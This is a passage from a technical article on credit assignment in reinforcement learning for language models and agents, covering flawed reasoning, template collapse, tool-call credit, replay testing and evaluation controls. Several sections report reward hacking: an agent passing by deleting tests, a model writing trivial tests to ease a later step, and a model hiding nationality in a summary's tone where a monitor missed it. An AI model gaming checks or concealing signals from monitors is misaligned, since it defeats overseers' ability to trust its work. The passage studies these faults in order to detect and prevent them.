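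A developer can check for the same problem by plotting the judge's average credit next to the verifier's success rate on held-out tasks. If credit keeps rising while success stays flat, either the judge has too much weight or the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. To tell which, the developer can compare continuations run from before and after a few dozen highly rated turns. PROVER reduces the risk because its judge never sets the credit itself.

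## Checking what the training has reinforced

A rising verifier score shows that the policy passes more often, but not why. An outcome-only reward strengthens everything in a successful attempt. If the repair agent misreads a log, recovers by luck and passes the tests, training reinforces the misreading along with the fix. If it passes by deleting a failing test, training reinforces the deletion. A developer therefore has to examine how the trained policy behaves and test whether the credit assigned to each step matches what that step contributed.

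### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a correct answer a flawed positive if any step of its reasoning is logically invalid, typically because the model guessed or skipped steps. They used Qwen3-32B to check three models' correct solutions to mathematics problems, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of the solutions. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30%.

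Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning all the same. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the same chance for incorrect reasoning, and p the share of attempts that reason correctly. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

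correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Correct reasoning therefore gains as long as α is larger than β, an assumption that Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. For the repair agent's diagnoses, with α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and p = σ = 0.5, the formulas give +0.6 for A and −0.6 for B, as before.

The assumption is plausible for reasoning as a whole. But β averages over every kind of incorrect reasoning, and a particular shortcut may succeed more often than sound reasoning does. For example:

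| Reasoning | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40% | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| Reliable shortcut | 10% | 1.0 | +0.98 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 50% | 0.1 | −0.82 |

Unsound reasoning succeeds only 25% of the time overall, so the assumption holds, but the shortcut still gets a larger advantage than sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce biases from pretraining that happen to produce right answers. Under these formulas, the pressure towards sound reasoning also nearly disappears once almost every attempt gets the right answer, because α and β are then both close to 1 and their difference is close to zero.

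Their experiments are consistent with this. They count a problem as solved in K tries only if some attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 tries. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems.

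Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training. The share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues saw no such rise, possibly because they used a different model and judge, but they also found that flawed reasoning persisted while accuracy improved.

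These figures depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical and flag harmless faults such as unsimplified fractions. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) has a better design for such an audit. Two models from different developers graded 239 correct solutions blind and independently, using a rubric that separates flaws that the answer depends on from other flaws. They agreed on 228, and a further check with manual review settled the rest. The solutions came only from AIME problems on which the compared training methods differed, so estimating the overall share of unsound solutions would require a random sample of correct answers.

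To discourage flawed positives, Ding and colleagues give a sound solution a reward of +1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. The group's mean reward is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. A flawed positive therefore has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and a negative one when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, so a weak policy can learn from flawed positives before training begins to discourage them. When they instead penalised flawed positives like wrong answers from the start, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with the ordinary reward. Both ways of scoring flawed positives rely on a judge to identify them, and the policy can learn to exploit that judge.

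### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A model may also settle on its answer before it reasons. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test for this by cutting the reasoning off after k tokens and making the model answer at once. With pₖ as the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning of T tokens, they compute

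CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means the reasoning hardly changed the answer. A separate measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. On puzzles where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about 5 points better on average than the one trained to reason. On the others, the model trained to reason did 18 points better.

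Low CIR also matters for credit assignment. If the probability of the right answer stays the same throughout the reasoning, the true advantages of the reasoning tokens are near zero, and the equal credit GRPO gives them is mostly noise.

On eight puzzles with very low scores, fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding CIR or sufficiency to the reward also raised these measures without reducing accuracy. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and many of the puzzles were evidently solvable without written reasoning, so the problem may be smaller on harder tasks.

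### Agents that repeat themselves

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on several interactive tasks. On Sokoban and a bandit task, where the agent chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the bandit task, the models' reasoning about the options was varied early in training but later repeated fixed phrases. The paper calls this the Echo Trap.

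PPO also collapsed, so the noisy equal credit that Zhang's survey blames can't be the whole cause. PPO took longer to collapse than GRPO on the bandit task and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a grid task where random slips on the ice make values hard to predict.

The spread of rewards sometimes fell before performance collapsed. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, both fell together around step 10. Once the gradient norm spiked, recovery was unlikely. The spread can also fall because the policy has mastered its tasks, and the success rate helps distinguish the two cases. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards helped PPO. On Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half avoided it.

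Many developers watch entropy, which measures how varied the policy's text is. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a fault that entropy misses. An agent's reasoning can vary between attempts at one task and still be interchangeable between tasks, which they call template collapse. With X as the input and Z as the reasoning,

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The total variety in the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of the mutual information between the input and the reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and the variety in the reasoning for a given input. Entropy monitoring tracks only the variety for a given input, so the measured entropy can stay high while the mutual information falls to zero.

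I is hard to compute directly, so the training code uses a matching test as a proxy. It computes the probability of each piece of reasoning under every task in the batch, then counts how often that probability is highest under the reasoning's own task. With eight tasks, reasoning that was fully interchangeable between tasks would match 12.5% of the time. The test needs no new attempts and no second model. In the *RAGEN-2* runs, the match rate fell well before task performance did. Across runs, the best measure of this kind correlated only modestly with success (+0.39), but did better than entropy (−0.11 to −0.14).

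The paper's explanation starts with groups whose rewards vary little, which provide almost no task gradient while the KL penalty and any entropy bonus keep acting on every input in the same way. A developer who uses neither term should therefore see less of this effect. Dropping the tasks with the least varied rewards raised PPO's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. With GRPO, it raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%. This filtering stopped helping when at least 80% of the moves on Frozen Lake were random, because the variation in reward then came mostly from luck.

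### Tool calls that lose credit

When an agent makes a good tool call but fails for another reason, GRPO discourages the call too. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* adds up the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group. With advantages counted per turn, the sum is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than successful ones.

Suppose a group has one success with four turns and 100 tool tokens, and one failure with eight turns and 320. The success has 25 tool tokens per turn and the failure 40. The advantages are +1.414 and −0.707, so the sum is

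100 × 1.414 − 320 × 0.707 = −85

In the paper, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. Its accuracy peaked and then fell below that of a model without tools. The trained model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer calls ran successfully. Failed calls often led to another call on the next turn. These retries were more common in attempts that ended in failure, so those attempts contained still more tool tokens. Averaging the loss over all tokens instead of giving each attempt equal weight changed the total tool credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

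A negative total doesn't by itself show that training suppresses tool use. Equal credit is still correct on average, and an agent may call tools more often when a task is already going badly. The danger probably comes from small samples. A negative advantage shifts probability from the call the agent wrote to alternatives, many of which are malformed because tool calls have a strict format.

The paper's remedy adds a constant to the advantages of a group's tool tokens if their mean is negative, compares the scores of attempts with and without tools, and rehearses calls from earlier successful attempts. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. Unlike an ordinary baseline, the constant makes training favour tools even on tasks where they don't help, because when the policy chooses between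 calling a tool and answering directly, the constant raises only the call's advantage. The comparison between attempts with and without tools may offset some of this.

### Exploits that take several steps

The repair agent could weaken the test suite in its first turn and submit a poor patch in its third. Neither step is enough alone, but together they earn the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and prevent it by restricting credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. Their method credits it only with

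r(own step) + r(approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. No later reward reaches the first step, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare an exploit there.

In one experiment, a language model writes test cases and then a program that has to pass them. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the programming step easy. The model trained with MONA, which gives the first step no credit for the second, scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on held-out tests. Both methods used ten seeds and the same step rewards, so the difference came from how credit was assigned.

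Another experiment used loan applications in which the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from its own summary. With ordinary training, it learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with doubt. A monitor did not detect this. Farquhar and colleagues exposed the signal by changing only the nationality in the input. The ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed the same.

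The hidden signal came back when approval depended on the outcome a frozen policy reached by finishing the task from each summary. The same weakness affects sampled continuations and value models trained on final scores. Both would correctly estimate that trivial tests raise the expected reward, so if the verifier has a loophole, the policy learns to use it faster when credit is more accurate.

MONA doesn't reinforce useful strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The method also needs a source of approval, because an outcome-only reward would give the repair agent's first three turns no reward. It doesn't prevent one-step exploits, such as writing a program that returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues considered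 MONA unnecessary for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tried learned models as the source of approval in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. None of the agents learned the exploit, but they became much worse at the task. These were short pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps.

### What to log

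| Fault | What to log | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound reasoning | Share of randomly chosen correct answers that two blind judges call sound | Accuracy rises and this share does not |
| Unused reasoning | Probability of the final answer after each tenth of the reasoning | It is already high near the start |
| Repetition | Spread of rewards within groups, average reward, gradient norm | The spread falls while tasks remain unsolved |
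| Template reasoning | How often reasoning matches its own task | The rate falls towards chance |
| Weakened tool use | Share of calls that run, retries, and tool tokens per turn in passes and failures | Fewer calls run while the number of calls is stable |
| Exploits | Score on a hidden verifier that training never uses | The training score rises and the hidden score does not |

Automatic measures can miss an exploit that nobody expected, so someone should also read a few successful attempts at each checkpoint. Attempts whose score has recently jumped are a good place to start.

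### Credit compared with what?

To test the credit itself, a developer has to say what quantity it should match. Zhang defines credit as a contrast between the action taken, a, and an alternative a′:

Δ = E[ R(with a) − R(with a′) | same state, a′ drawn from q, protocol ρ ]

Here q is a stated distribution of alternatives. The protocol ρ fixes everything that follows, including the policy that continues, the step limit, the verifier and the treatment of random events. If q is the policy itself, Δ is the advantage. Other choices give other numbers for the same action, as the repair agent's diagnosis A shows:

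| Policy's chance of choosing A | Credit compared with the policy's own choice | Credit compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.06 | +0.6 |

Two methods can therefore disagree about a step while both are correct.

Zhang proves that the average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of Δ if the code restores the same state before each action and follows the same protocol after it. Estimating Δ from logged attempts requires stronger assumptions. Within each state, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, and both actions must sometimes occur. Scores from value models, process reward models and judges are only predictions until someone checks them against continuations or interventions.

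Numbers show how Zhang's hidden-coin example breaks the first of these assumptions. Suppose an engineer can see which of two servers is faulty and always restarts that one. The log records the restart and the success, but not how the engineer knew. Each server is faulty half the time. In the table, the results in bold are in the log, and the others never happened:

| | Restart 0 when 0 is faulty | Restart 1 when 0 is faulty | Restart 0 when 1 is faulty | Restart 1 when 1 is faulty | Average credit for restarting 1 instead of 0 |
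|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World I | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** | ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = +½ |
| World II | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** | ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 1) = −½ |

Both worlds produce the same log, so we can't tell from it even whether the credit should be positive or negative, and more logs don't help. We could find out by restoring each situation and trying the other restart.

### Measuring credit by replay

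Such a test can use a few dozen turns from recent attempts. For each turn, the code restores the state before it, samples several actions from the current policy, and runs many continuations after each action. The developer uses the results to check whether the assigned credit ranks the actions correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran this kind of check on PPO's value model, with 256 continuations per state. For GRPO, the credit has to be averaged over many attempts with the same action, because the credit from a single attempt includes all the luck in its outcome.

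The test is less precise with fewer continuations. With n continuations each before and after diagnosis A, the standard error of the measured gain is √((0.25 + 0.16)/n), which is 0.16 for n = 16 and 0.04 for n = 256. If the true credits of different turns have a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect credit rule would have a correlation of only about 0.53 with the measurements at n = 16, compared with 0.93 at n = 256, so a low correlation may come from measurement noise.

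Replay has errors of its own. Zhang distinguishes three operations that papers often treat as the same:

- Re-feeding the text gives the model the same words but recomputes its internal state.
- Resuming the decoder also restores the stored internal state and the state of the random sampler.
- Restoring the environment brings back files, databases and sessions, which neither of the other operations does.

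Matteson (2026), cited by Zhang, found that feeding text through the model again can add noise to token-level credit. One likely reason is that rounding can differ when the model processes the same text in a different batch. The resulting small difference in probability can change one sampled token, and everything after it may then differ.

To measure this noise, a developer can restore the same state twice, replay the same action, and compare the average scores of the two branches. The true difference is zero. With 64 continuations per branch and a success rate of 0.5, sampling alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25/64) = 0.088. If the standard deviation across many such pairs is 0.12, replay contributes about √(0.12² − 0.088²) = 0.08. Running more continuations from the same two restored states wouldn't reduce the replay noise, so a single measured credit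 below roughly 0.08 is unreliable.

A constant shift in replay scores needs a separate check because comparing the two branches doesn't reveal it. For instance, if a login expires before every replay, both branches fail equally often. Replaying some attempts from just before their last turn and comparing the new scores with the original ones would reveal the shift.

### What a claim of better credit needs

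A higher benchmark score doesn't show that a new method assigns credit better. The comparison needs several controls:

- **Equal budgets.** Both methods should get the same number of attempts and the same processor time, including continuations, judge calls and preparation of a value model. PROVER's comparison with GRPO matched the number of attempts, but *T1*'s did not.
- **A tuned GRPO baseline.** Its learning rate, normalisation and group size deserve as much search as the new method's settings.
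- **Several training runs.** If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. With five runs of each method it is 1.3.
- **An ablation of the credit rule alone.** Without one, Guo and colleagues' segment credit would have seemed responsible for gains that came mostly from their token mask.

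*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) meets the last of these well. Like TRACE, its method credits a search by how much it raises the probability of the right answer. But the model that computes this probability is given only the question and the retrieved documents, so the agent can't get credit by naming candidate answers in its queries. The GRPO baseline uses the same loss with the weight of this credit set to zero, and every method was trained on 65,536 attempts. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was higher than GRPO's by 1.03 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.80 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The methods had equal numbers of attempts, but scoring documents took extra computation, and a gain of one point could easily be variation between runs.

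Zhang's survey examined what 42 papers on credit assignment report about comparators, equal budgets, ablations, computing overhead, uncertainty and replay, and found gaps. The papers are not a random sample, so the survey can't show how common these gaps are across the field. It also classifies the methods by the difficulties they try to address. Of the 42 papers, 32 respond to the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps, 19 to limits on replay, and only 10 to hidden state, which can leave it unclear whether a step deserves positive or negative credit.
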